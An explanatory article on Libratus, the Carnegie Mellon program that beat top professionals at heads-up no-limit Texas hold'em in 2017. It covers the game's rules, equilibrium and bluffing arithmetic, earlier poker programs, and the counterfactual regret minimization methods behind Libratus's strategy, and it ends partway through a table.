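# Libratus and the 2017 Defeat of Top Professionals at Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em

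## The game, and why hidden cards make it hard for a machine

Libratus is a poker program that Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, and Tuomas Sandholm, a computer science professor, built at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists and beat them by a wide margin. No program had done that before in a game this large where each player holds cards the other cannot see.

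Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. "Heads-up" means that two people play, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers shorten "heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em" to HUNL.

### How a hand goes

Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind from the dealer and the big blind, which is twice as large, from the opponent. In the Libratus match these were 50 and 100 chips. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds, the pre-flop, begins. Three public cards follow, face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each deal.

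A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player who faces no bet can bet or check, which means declining to bet. A bet or raise can be any whole number of chips that is at least the big blind and no smaller than the last bet or raise in that round, though a player may always bet everything. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in later rounds. If nobody folds, both players show their cards after the river, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the five public ones. The players then swap positions for the next hand.

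Each player begins every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, whatever happened in the hand before. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the appendix to a paper on a rival program, calls this format Doyle's Game, after Doyle Brunson, the professional who publicised it. The format appeals to researchers because every hand is an independent sample of the same game.

Card Player's *Poker Pros Climbing Out Of The Hole In Heads-Up Battle Against Machine* described one hand from the match. Dong Kim, one of the four professionals, was the dealer and held the nine of hearts and the seven of spades. He raised to 274 chips and Libratus called. The flop brought the six of spades, the five of hearts and the four of spades; Libratus bet 274 and Kim called. The turn was the eight of hearts, which gave Kim a straight. Libratus bet 274 again, Kim raised to 3,151, and Libratus called, bringing the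 pot to about 7,400 chips. The river was the nine of spades, an awkward card for Kim because anyone with two spades now had a flush, which beats a straight. Libratus bet nearly 15,000, about twice the pot. Kim thought for a long time and called. Libratus turned over two eights, which gave it three of a kind, and lost.

Kim won roughly 187 big blinds on that hand. Since stakes differ from game to game, researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand, so 10 mbb/hand equals one big blind per hundred hands. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/hand (1,000 as the big blind, 500 as the small). By a rule of thumb in the DeepStack appendix, a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/hand. Libratus averaged a win of 147 mbb/hand over the whole match, while Kim's one call won him roughly 187,000 mbb. Swings of that size help explain why a match between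 strong players has to be very long.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Chess, checkers and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players see the whole position. HUNL is an imperfect-information game because each player's cards are hidden from the other. When Kim faced the bet on the river, he could see seven cards, which left 45 unseen and 990 possible pairs for Libratus. He couldn't tell those 990 situations apart, so he had to make one decision for all of them. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set, referred to below as a decision point. A strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at every decision point, for instance "call 60% of the time here and fold 40%".

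HUNL is also zero-sum, since whatever one player wins the other loses. Nash equilibrium gives a good account of what playing well means in such games. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. John Nash introduced the idea in his doctoral dissertation, and Sandholm notes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that poker was the only application in it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the players alternate positions. They need to alternate because one position can have an advantage. In the limit version of the game, where the rules fix the bet sizes, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) puts the dealer's advantage at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand.

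In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. So the two strategies tie when they meet, although one of them is perfect and the other loses every game to anyone who notices. Exploitability captures the difference: it is how much more a strategy loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it as

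exp(σ₁) = u₁(σ\*) − u₁(σ₁, BR(σ₁)),

where u₁ is the first player's average payoff, σ\* is an equilibrium and BR(σ₁) is the opponent's best response to the strategy σ₁. Random choice in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of zero. Always playing rock has an exploitability of one full stake per game.

The equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors also gives up easy wins in exchange for safety. That player only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while someone who noticed the pattern would win every time. An equilibrium strategy protects against the best possible opponent, but it profits from a weak one only when that opponent's mistakes lose money against it.

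This guarantee depends on having only two players, which is one reason researchers settled on the heads-up game as their main benchmark for imperfect information. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) gives two further reasons, both practical. With three or more players, some can collude against another, and a bad player can lose so many chips to a mediocre one that the mediocre player looks brilliant. Neither can happen with two players, and the match has a clear winner.

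### A bluff, worked out

Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the last betting round with 100 chips in the pot. Anna's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She can bet 100 chips or check, in which case they show their cards. If she bets, Ben can call or fold. Ferguson and Ferguson solve the general form of this game in *The Endgame in Poker*.

Anna should bet all her winning hands, because checking wins the 100 chips in the pot and betting can only add to that. With a losing hand, she can check and win nothing, or bluff. The table gives her average winnings from this point on for different bluffing rates.

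| Share of losing hands Anna bluffs with | If Ben always calls | If Ben always folds | The worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A quarter | 87.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Half | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Three quarters | 62.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| All | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Ben has no reason to choose the column that suits Anna, so the last column is the one that matters. It is highest when she bluffs with half of her losing hands. In four typical deals, she then bets two winning hands, bluffs with one losing hand and checks the other, so a third of her bets are bluffs. When Ben calls, he wins 200 if she is bluffing and loses 100 if she isn't. With one bluff in every three bets, he breaks even on average and can't gain by calling more or less often.

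The same reasoning determines how often Ben should call. Anna risks 100 chips to win 100 when she bluffs, so she breaks even if he calls half the time. If he calls less often, she profits by bluffing with every losing hand. If he calls more often, she stops bluffing and wins more with her good hands. In the general solution, with a pot of 2a, a bet of b and a probability P that Anna has the winning hand, she bluffs with a share b/(2a + b) × P/(1 − P) of her losing hands and Ben folds with probability b/(2a + b). Both values are one half when a = 50, b = 100 and P = 1/2.

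A bluff is worth 100 chips to Anna if she hardly ever bluffs and Ben has responded by always folding. If she always bluffs and he always calls, each bluff loses her 100. At equilibrium a bluff is worth exactly zero, but bluffing still helps her because Ben has to call half the time, which raises the average earnings of her winning hands from 100 to 150. This is what Brown and Sandholm mean when they write that the value of an action depends on the probability with which a player takes it. In chess, by contrast, a move that forces mate still does so if the player makes it every time. A poker program therefore has to find the right mixture of actions, and exploitability measures how far off its mixture is. If Anna never bluffs, for instance, she can guarantee only 50 chips a hand instead of 75, so her exploitability is 25 chips a hand.

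If Anna's chance of holding the winning hand is two thirds or more, Ben should fold to a pot-sized bet every time instead of calling half the time. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) reports a weaker form of this effect across 100,000 random small games: the stronger the bettor's possible hands were compared with the caller's, the less often the caller should call.

Real hands don't divide neatly into certain winners and certain losers, either. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, analysed a model in which each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 and the higher number wins. For a pot-sized bet, Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* derives a solution in which the first player bets with the best two ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and checks with the rest. Bluffs again make up a third of the bets. The player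 bluffs with the worst hands because doing so gives up almost nothing, whereas a middling hand can still win if both players show their cards. In *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026), which studies a variant with a minimum and a maximum bet, the bettor also bluffs with the weakest hands.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on nerve, faces or lying, so a player can bluff correctly without reading opponents. Doyle Brunson wrote in 1979 that no computer would ever play world-class poker because "It's a people game", a line Brown later quoted in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for his thesis. Brunson had a point about poker as most people play it, since much of the money comes from reading weak opponents. But in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that Libratus did not look for tells, the small habits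 that give a player away, and never used the cards its opponents showed at the end of a hand.

Kim's call is consistent with the same arithmetic. A player who calls a bet of twice the pot risks two units to win three, so calling breaks even if 40% of such bets are bluffs. Kim told Card Player that "the bot will have bluffs here", and that the seven of spades was the best card to hold short of having a flush. With that card in Kim's hand, Libratus could hold 36 two-spade combinations instead of 45.

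### The size of the game

Anna and Ben's game has three decision points, two for her and one for him. Johanson (2013) calculated in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that HUNL with 20,000-chip stacks has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹. Sandholm told Engadget in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) that the number of possible situations exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. It does so by a very large margin.

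HUNL is usually compared with limit hold'em, which has about 10¹³ decision points. That figure is calculated after merging hands that differ only in their suits, which reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169, but the figure for HUNL is calculated before merging. Limit has 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points without merging, and HUNL has 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ with it. The mismatch makes no substantial difference, since HUNL is about 2 × 10¹⁴⁷ times larger on either count.

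A better reason to be wary of the big number is that it depends heavily on how finely the chips are divided. In 2009 the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research programs play each other, used blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks of 400, and by Johanson's count that game had 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ decision points. In 2010 the competitors raised the blinds to 50 and 100 and the stacks to 20,000. The stacks were still worth 200 big blinds, but the count rose to 10¹⁶¹, so over two thirds of the exponent comes from the finer bet sizes. A bet of 101 chips is hardly a different decision from a bet of 99, as Johanson remarks. A program that treats them alike loses very little. Even so, the 2009 version was far too large to solve outright. The standard method would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ yottabytes of memory, and a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

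Size doesn't explain why poker took so long either. Limit hold'em has fewer possible states than checkers, yet Bowling and colleagues note that 17 years passed between the first game a checkers program won against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and the first meaningful match a program won against professionals at limit hold'em. In checkers or chess, a program can search forward from the current position and ignore how the players reached it, but in poker it can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation, because the right play depends on what both players would have done with other cards and in situations that never arose. When Kim raised on the turn, the right response for Libratus depended not only on its two eights but also on every other hand it would have played the same way up to that point.

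## Poker programs before Libratus, and the loss of 2015

Mathematicians took up poker long before programmers did. The computer scientist Nicholas Findler worked on a poker program on and off for 20 years, but few of his colleagues showed any interest, according to *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*. This changed in the 1990s at the University of Alberta, where Darse Billings, a professional player who had returned to graduate school, and the professor Jonathan Schaeffer built a program called Loki. It estimated what its opponents held and then followed the advice in David Sklansky's *The Theory of Poker*. Loki ranked in the top 5% of limit hold'em players on one internet server at tables with several players, according to McManus (2008) in the Card Player article *LH and AI*, but it lost badly when it played one-on-one against an expert.

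Daphne Koller, then at Stanford, tried to compute an equilibrium from the rules alone, without considering opponents' habits. Her program was much faster than earlier methods, but full-size poker was still far too large for it. In 1997 she and Avi Pfeffer wrote that it was "unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve such games.

Researchers got around this by solving a smaller game, called an abstraction, and hoping that the solution would also work in the full game. In 2003 Billings, Burch and colleagues shrank two-player limit hold'em by a factor of about 100 billion in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*. They allowed one fewer raise in each round, solved different stages of the hand separately, and sorted each player's possible hands into six or seven groups, or "buckets". The resulting programs played every hand in a bucket the same way.

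One of these programs, PsOpti1, played 7,030 hands against Gautam Rao, a very successful online professional, and lost by 48 mbb/hand. A single hand had a standard deviation of about 6,000 mbb, so luck alone would typically move the average over that many hands by about 70 mbb, and the match was too short to show which player was better. Rao did better once he became less aggressive, and he could be as predictable as he liked while testing the program because it did not adjust to how he played. "Once you add opponent modeling to it, it will kill everyone," he said. Billings and colleagues also thought that a program would almost certainly need to model its opponents to surpass all humans. They were wrong about two-player poker, since Libratus beat top professionals 14 years later without modeling them, apart from recording which bet sizes they used.

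### Polaris and the limit game

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006. Alberta's programs won 26 of its 45 events up to 2014 and came second or third in another 17, according to *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016), a thesis by a member of the Alberta group. From 2007 the group computed its strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in the past. CFR could handle much larger abstractions than earlier methods, and most of the strongest competitors adopted it.

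In July 2007 the group entered a program called Polaris in a limit hold'em match against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in Vancouver. They played four sessions of 500 hands each, in separate rooms, against separate copies of Polaris. Polaris received the same cards in one room that Laak received in the other. This format, called duplicate poker, removes much of the luck because good cards help both sides equally. Johanson puts the standard deviation at about 5,000 mbb for one ordinary hand and 1,800 mbb for the average of a mirrored pair. For the average of two unrelated hands it would be about 3,500 mbb, so mirrored hands give the same precision as roughly four times as many ordinary hands.

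Even this wasn't enough to make the result statistically significant. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, Eslami lost $2,275 and Laak won $2,670, so the humans finished $395 ahead. With a $10 big blind, that was a margin of about 10 mbb/hand, and the standard error was about 40. The humans won two sessions, lost one and drew one. Laak said afterwards that the bots were closing in.

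The rematch took place in July 2008, partly online and partly in Las Vegas, against seven specialists in the limit game, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered its best player in the world. Polaris now had five strategies and switched to whichever seemed to work best against the current opponent. After five of the six sessions, each side had won two. Polaris won the last, beating both Hawrilenko and his partner, IJay Palansky. The results table from the University of Alberta (2008) adds up to a $195,000 lead for Polaris. With a big blind of $1,000, that is 32.5 mbb/hand over 6,000 hands, or about one standard error.

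Luck alone could easily have produced the raw score in the first meaningful match that a program won against poker professionals. Johanson later found better evidence by using the group's exact knowledge of Polaris's strategy. He calculated how likely Polaris was to have played the same way with every other pair of cards, and scored each hand as an average over all of them. Combined with another correction for luck, this cut the standard deviation of a mirrored pair to between 560 and 770 mbb. On the new scores, Polaris came out ahead in all four sessions of 2007, three of them at the 95% level, although it had officially lost that match. It also came out ahead in four of the five 2008 sessions he could analyse, and three of those results were significant. Polaris was probably the better player in both years.

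This did little to change expectations about the no-limit game. McManus wrote at the end of 2008 that people widely assumed Polaris would have almost no chance against top professionals at no-limit.

### Cepheus: "essentially solved"

In January 2015 the Alberta group announced that its new program, Cepheus, had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb/hand, so an opponent who knew its strategy and played perfectly against it would win, on average, less than one big blind per thousand hands.

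"Essentially" here means that even a flawless opponent who played Cepheus for a lifetime would have more than a one in 20 chance of finishing behind. A lifetime is taken as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5,000 mbb per hand, the average result over that many hands has a standard error of 0.64 mbb. An opponent needs an edge of about 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb/hand, to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, and Cepheus loses slightly less than that to a flawless opponent.

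The group succeeded by giving up abstraction. According to Johanson, the group first tried to solve larger and larger abstractions, expecting exploitability to eventually fall low enough. The trend suggested that exploitability would reach 1 mbb/hand only when the abstract game was as big as the real one. The group then used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR by the independent programmer Oskari Tammelin, and found a way to compress the data to 11 terabytes. The computation took 900 processor-years.

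No-limit hold'em was far too large for the same treatment. The best no-limit programs still had to solve an abstraction and hope.

### The Claudico match

At Carnegie Mellon, Tuomas Sandholm and two doctoral students, Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried, had built such a program. Tartanian7 won the no-limit event at the 2014 computer competition and beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin. They improved it over the next eight months and named the new version Claudico, Latin for "I limp". To limp is to open the betting by merely calling the big blind, which poker books treat as a beginner's mistake. Claudico did it with nearly 10% of its hands, apparently at a profit. (Cepheus agrees with the books about limit hold'em, and limps 0.06% of the time.)

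The match ran from 24 April to 8 May 2015 at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, with the same blinds and stacks as the Libratus match two years later. It was the first match between a no-limit program and top professionals. Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les each played 20,000 hands. Polk played the mirror image of Les's hands, and Kim played the mirror image of Li's. The four played in two rooms, with the members of each pair separated. Polk had ranked himself first in the world at this form of poker, Kim second and Li third.

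The chips had no cash value, but the players shared a prize fund of $100,000. Each received at least $10,000, and the top three divided the other $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the fourth. This gave them a reason to keep trying even when the team was well ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* reported from the casino that they played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often stayed up several more hours to look for weaknesses in the day's hands.

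| Player | Chips won from Claudico | Prize by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | $44,676 |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | $26,735 |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | $18,589 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | $10,000 |
| Total | 732,713 | $100,000 |

The humans' lead of 732,713 chips comes to 9.16 big blinds per hundred hands, or 92 mbb/hand. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), nevertheless called the result a "statistical tie" because the lead fell short of statistical significance. It also compared the lead with the $170 million "bet" during the match, which makes the lead look tiny, but the total amount bet is a poor basis for judging it. By the usual measure, winnings per hand, the humans won at nearly twice the 50 mbb/hand that a professional aims for.

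The players disagreed with the university. If Claudico had been ahead, Polk told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't think they'd have the same attitude." He pointed out that the humans had won on nine of the 13 full days. This is fairly weak evidence, because a bot of equal skill would lose at least nine of 13 days about 13% of the time. Card Player also called the match a win for the players in its article *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*.

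One of Claudico's own developers did too. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Missing the 95% threshold leaves real doubt about who was better, but it isn't evidence of a tie. The best single estimate was still that Claudico was losing 92 mbb/hand.

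Les called the progress since Tartanian7 "huge". Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, guessed that programs would master no-limit in one to three years, and they did so in less than two.

### Rounding the opponent's bets

Claudico's strategy came from an abstraction with about 10¹⁴ states, compared with 10¹⁶⁵ in the real game. Its developers ran CFR on 961 processor cores for several months and got a strategy that filled two terabytes. They hand-picked the few bet sizes in the abstraction, which ranged from a tenth of the pot to all-in. The humans could bet any amount. When they chose a size missing from the abstraction, called an off-tree action, Claudico had to treat it as one of the sizes in the abstraction, a step called action translation.

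Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction. Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, when the nearest known sizes are a check and a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, so

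f(0.2) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6.

Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six and as a bet of 125 the other five times.

Simple proportion would give one in five, because 0.2 is four fifths of the way from 0 to 0.25. The formula comes from solving small poker games, and the game between Anna and Ben shows why the two differ. Ben should call a bet of x times the pot with probability 1/(1 + x), which is five times in six for a fifth of the pot and four times in five for a quarter. Suppose he knows only the answer for a quarter. When Anna bets a fifth, he treats the bet as a check one time in six, and never folds to it, and as a quarter the rest of the time. He then continues with probability 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 5/6, which is the correct frequency. If he used simple proportion instead, he would continue slightly too often.

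But it gets the pot wrong. If Claudico called the bet of 100, the real pot would be 700 chips, but its strategy for the rest of the hand would assume 500 or 750. On the next round it would choose its bets as fractions of the wrong pot, and the error could grow. Ganzfried calls this the off-tree problem, and two hands from the match show how it could hurt Claudico's play.

In the first, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit. It put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop, then folded to a raise from an opponent with two nines. Ganzfried says that Claudico needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify a call, and against two nines it would have won about 33%. The 25% fits an all-in decision, in which Claudico would put in its last 10,000 chips to make a pot of 40,000. However, Claudico had rounded an earlier raise down, so it chose its action as if it had put in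 only about 7,000. A call would then require 13,000 chips for the same pot, and Claudico would need to win 32.5% of the time. With those numbers, folding is sensible against an opponent who might also hold a pair of aces or kings.

In the second hand Claudico had a king and a ten. By the turn it had top pair and needed one more diamond for a flush. It had put about three quarters of its chips into the pot when its opponent moved all-in, and it folded. Calling would have taken about 5,000 chips for a pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only one time in eight. It was actually ahead, because the opponent had an ace and a two, with no pair but a chance of a higher flush. The mistake began on the flop, where the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula made Claudico treat such a raise as a call only about 3% of the time, but it did so here, and from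 then on it played as if the pot were much smaller.

After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the log files of both hands and agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size on which Claudico based its decision. Each mistake required an unlucky random choice, but opponents who know about the problem can keep choosing awkward bet sizes until a mistake occurs. Polk seems to have considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

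A better formula wouldn't have solved the problem, because an abstraction can hold only so many bet sizes before it becomes too large to solve, and there will always be gaps between them. Some Alberta programs tried to correct the pot by making a bet they wouldn't otherwise have made, which is itself a mistake. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) calls randomising between the two nearest sizes "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound", and gives the example of a bet of 12,000 when the abstraction contains only 10,000 and 15,000.

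Claudico partly remedied this on the river, where it discarded its stored strategy and computed a new one during play, using the true size of the pot. The method had no theoretical guarantee, but Polk thought Claudico played best on the river. It did not help in the two hands above because Claudico folded both before the river.

Claudico's river play had a different flaw. It once bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700, with three spades on the table and none in its hand. A bluff that size has to succeed 92% of the time to break even, so it matters that the opponent rarely has a flush. Holding one spade makes a flush less likely for the opponent, as with Kim's seven of spades against Libratus, so a weak hand with a spade is a much better bluff than one without. Claudico's river solver put both in the same bucket because they were equally likely to win if the players showed their cards.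 The developers noticed the problem during the match and removed the very large bets, perhaps too hastily. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money for Claudico.

### A simple adversary

The professionals won 92 mbb/hand from Claudico without access to its strategy. A strategy's exploitability is the most that an opponent who knew it could win on average. Nobody could compute this for a full no-limit strategy, but Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a method that finds a lower bound with little computation.

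The adversary starts by treating all the hands its opponent could hold as equally likely. Each time the opponent acts, the adversary looks up how often the opponent's strategy takes that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. When its own turn comes, it assumes that nobody will bet again after this action. It then works out the average value of each option and picks the best. If there is no bet to match, the value of betting a chips is

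F × pot + (1 − F) × (W × (pot + a) − (1 − W) × a),

where F is the probability that the opponent folds and W is the adversary's chance of winning if the opponent calls. Suppose the pot is 100, the adversary considers betting 100, the opponent would fold 60% of the time, and the adversary would win 30% of the time after a call. The bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56 chips. If checking would win the pot 40% of the time, it is worth 40, so the adversary bets.

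This is a crude way to play, since it looks only one move ahead. But it is legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent would, and its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling ran it against two older Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean, and against Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 competition. The table gives its winnings in mbb/hand.

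| Options open to the adversary | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, on the turn and river | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, on the turn and river | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, and each of these programs could lose at least four times that much. Yet they were closely matched in competition, where the margin in every match among the 2016 top three was less than 24 mbb/hand. Slumbot even beat Act1, although Act1 did better against the adversary. Tournament results between programs were therefore a very poor measure of how far any of them was from an equilibrium.

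Schmid attributes these losses to the rounding of bets, but for the four programs in the table most of the loss had another cause. Pot-sized and all-in bets are almost always part of a program's abstraction, so the second row involves little or no rounding, yet it shows most of the loss. When Lisý and Bowling limited the adversary to the exact bet sizes in the two Hyperborean abstractions, it still won over 4,700 mbb/hand from each. They concluded that the main cause was the grouping of cards.

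They also tested a program that distinguished every hand instead of grouping them, but knew only pot-sized and all-in bets, in a version of the game with 100 big blinds. The adversary lost 536 mbb/hand when it kept to those sizes, but won 2,403 when it could use 56 sizes. Randomised rounding reduced its winnings only to about 1,980. A program with limited memory could distinguish more hands or more bets, and either choice left a large weakness an opponent could exploit.

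The adversary could look up what its opponent would do with every possible hand, while the professionals had to infer it from play, so these figures don't mean that a human could have won thousands of mbb/hand. Lisý and Bowling didn't test Claudico. They also didn't test Baby Tartanian8, the Carnegie Mellon program that won in 2016, because its developers couldn't take part before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable as well, since its strategy had been simplified to fit the competition's disk limit. Their paper appeared in December 2016 and concluded that getting close to an equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would take "a substantial paradigm shift".

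## Libratus's precomputed strategy

Libratus began much as Claudico did. Before the match, its developers used a form of CFR to solve an abstraction of the game, producing a strategy they called the blueprint. But Libratus normally followed the blueprint only in the first two betting rounds and computed its strategy for the later rounds during play. The blueprint could therefore be very detailed in the first two rounds and rough in the others.

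### Regret matching

CFR relies on a rule called regret matching. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won in total so far by always taking that action instead of following the strategy they used. Suppose a player's regrets for calling, raising and folding are 3, 1 and −2 chips. The player ignores the negative regret and chooses between the other two actions in proportion to their regrets, so they call 3/4 of the time, raise 1/4 of the time and never fold. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

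The player then updates the regrets after each hand. Suppose calling would have lost 2 chips this time, raising would have won 2 and folding would have broken even. The player's mixture was worth 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1. Calling did 1 chip worse than that, raising did 3 better and folding did 1 better, so the regrets become 2, 4 and −1. Next time the player calls a third of the time and raises two thirds of the time.

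Two players who follow this rule may never settle on fixed strategies. If Ben calls Anna's bets too often, her regret for checking her losing hands grows until she stops bluffing. Ben's regret for folding then grows until he stops calling, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Their strategies can keep circling the equilibrium, but the average of all the strategies they have used approaches it.

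This happens because regret matching makes each player's average regret shrink towards zero. Suppose both players' average regret is at most ε chips per hand, and Anna has won an average of g chips per hand. Then no single strategy would have won her more than g + ε per hand against the strategies Ben used, or equivalently against their average. Ben's average strategy therefore loses at most g + ε per hand, whatever Anna does. By the same argument, Anna's average strategy wins at least g − ε per hand, whatever Ben does. These two guarantees are only 2ε apart, so neither average strategy is more than 2ε worse than an equilibrium strategy. The argument works only for two-player zero-sum games, because it treats Anna's winnings and Ben's losses as the same number.

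### Counterfactual regret

A complete poker strategy covers a vast number of decision points, and keeping a regret for every possible complete strategy would be hopeless. CFR keeps a separate set of regrets at each decision point instead. It defines the value of an action a at a decision point I as

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a),

where the sum runs over all the situations h that the player can't tell apart at that point. Here u(h, a) is the player's average payoff from taking the action in situation h, if both players follow their current strategies afterwards. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to h, leaving out the player's own choices. The counterfactual regret for the action is v(I, a) minus the average value of the player's current mixture at that point.

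Suppose Anna currently bets with every hand and Ben calls half the time. When Ben faces a bet, Anna has the winning hand with probability 1/2, and calling loses him 100 chips. Otherwise she is bluffing, and calling wins him 200. Calling is worth 1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 200 = 50, folding is worth 0, and his mixture is worth 25. His regret for calling goes up by 25, and his regret for folding goes down by 25.

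Regret at a decision point is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own earlier choices and assumes that the player was trying to get there. The algorithm can therefore improve decisions that the current strategy never reaches. According to teaching slides from Swarthmore College, the regret of a whole strategy is never more than the sum of its counterfactual regrets at all the decision points, and regret matching makes the average regret at each point decline over time. Small improvements at each point therefore bring the whole strategy towards equilibrium. Progress can be slow because the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the error can take four times as many iterations.

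### One iteration of Monte Carlo CFR

Plain CFR goes through the entire game on every iteration. Libratus's developers used Monte Carlo CFR, which goes through only a small random part of it. On each iteration, the algorithm deals one set of cards and chooses one player as the traverser. It tries every action available to the traverser and updates each action's regret. At each of the opponent's decision points, it picks one action at random according to the opponent's current strategy.

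The payoffs in a small example from Brown's thesis slides can show how the version in Libratus worked. The traverser acts first and can check or bet. All regrets are still zero, so every choice has equal probability.

1. The traverser checks. The algorithm samples one reply for the opponent, after which the traverser has two options, worth $50 and $100. Their average is $75, so the regrets for them become −25 and +25.
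2. The algorithm goes back and has the traverser bet instead. It again samples one reply, and this time the traverser's two options are worth −$500 and $100. Their average is −$200, so the regrets become −300 and +300.
3. The algorithm passes the two averages back to the first decision. Checking was worth $75 and betting −$200, which average −$62.50. The regret for checking becomes +137.50 and the regret for betting −137.50.

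The players then swap roles for the next iteration. If the same cards and replies come up the next time this player is the traverser, the player will choose the $100 option after either betting or checking, so the two actions will be worth the same. Betting had looked bad only because the traverser chose at random afterward.

One sampled iteration gives a noisy estimate of the regrets, but the estimates are right on average and each one takes very little computation. The algorithm also tracks the average strategy by adding one to an action's count whenever it samples that action for the opponent. At the end, it turns the counts at each decision point into probabilities, which make up the blueprint.

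The random choices of the first iterations can affect the strategy for a long time. In another example from Brown's slides, a player has three options worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration the player picks each a third of the time and gets −333,333 on average, so the regrets for the first two options become 333,333 and 333,334. The player then never picks the third option again, but chooses almost equally between the other two, and their regrets change by only about half a unit per iteration. CFR+, the variant that solved limit hold'em, needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the best option. It needs only 970 if each iteration is weighted by its number, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, developed this idea into an algorithm that outperformed CFR+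 in every game they tested. The algorithm came after Libratus, whose blueprint gave early and late iterations equal weight.

### The abstraction

The blueprint came from an abstraction with about 10¹² decision points, compared with 10¹⁶¹ in the full game. (The figure of 10¹⁴ for Claudico counts game states, which also distinguish the opponent's cards, so it doesn't mean that Claudico's abstraction was larger.)

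In the first two rounds, the developers merged only hands that differ just in their suits, which loses nothing. The table's exact numbers of distinct hands come from *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), a paper on a later program called Pluribus.

| Round | Distinct hands | Groups in Libratus's abstraction | Average hands per group |
|---|---|---|---|
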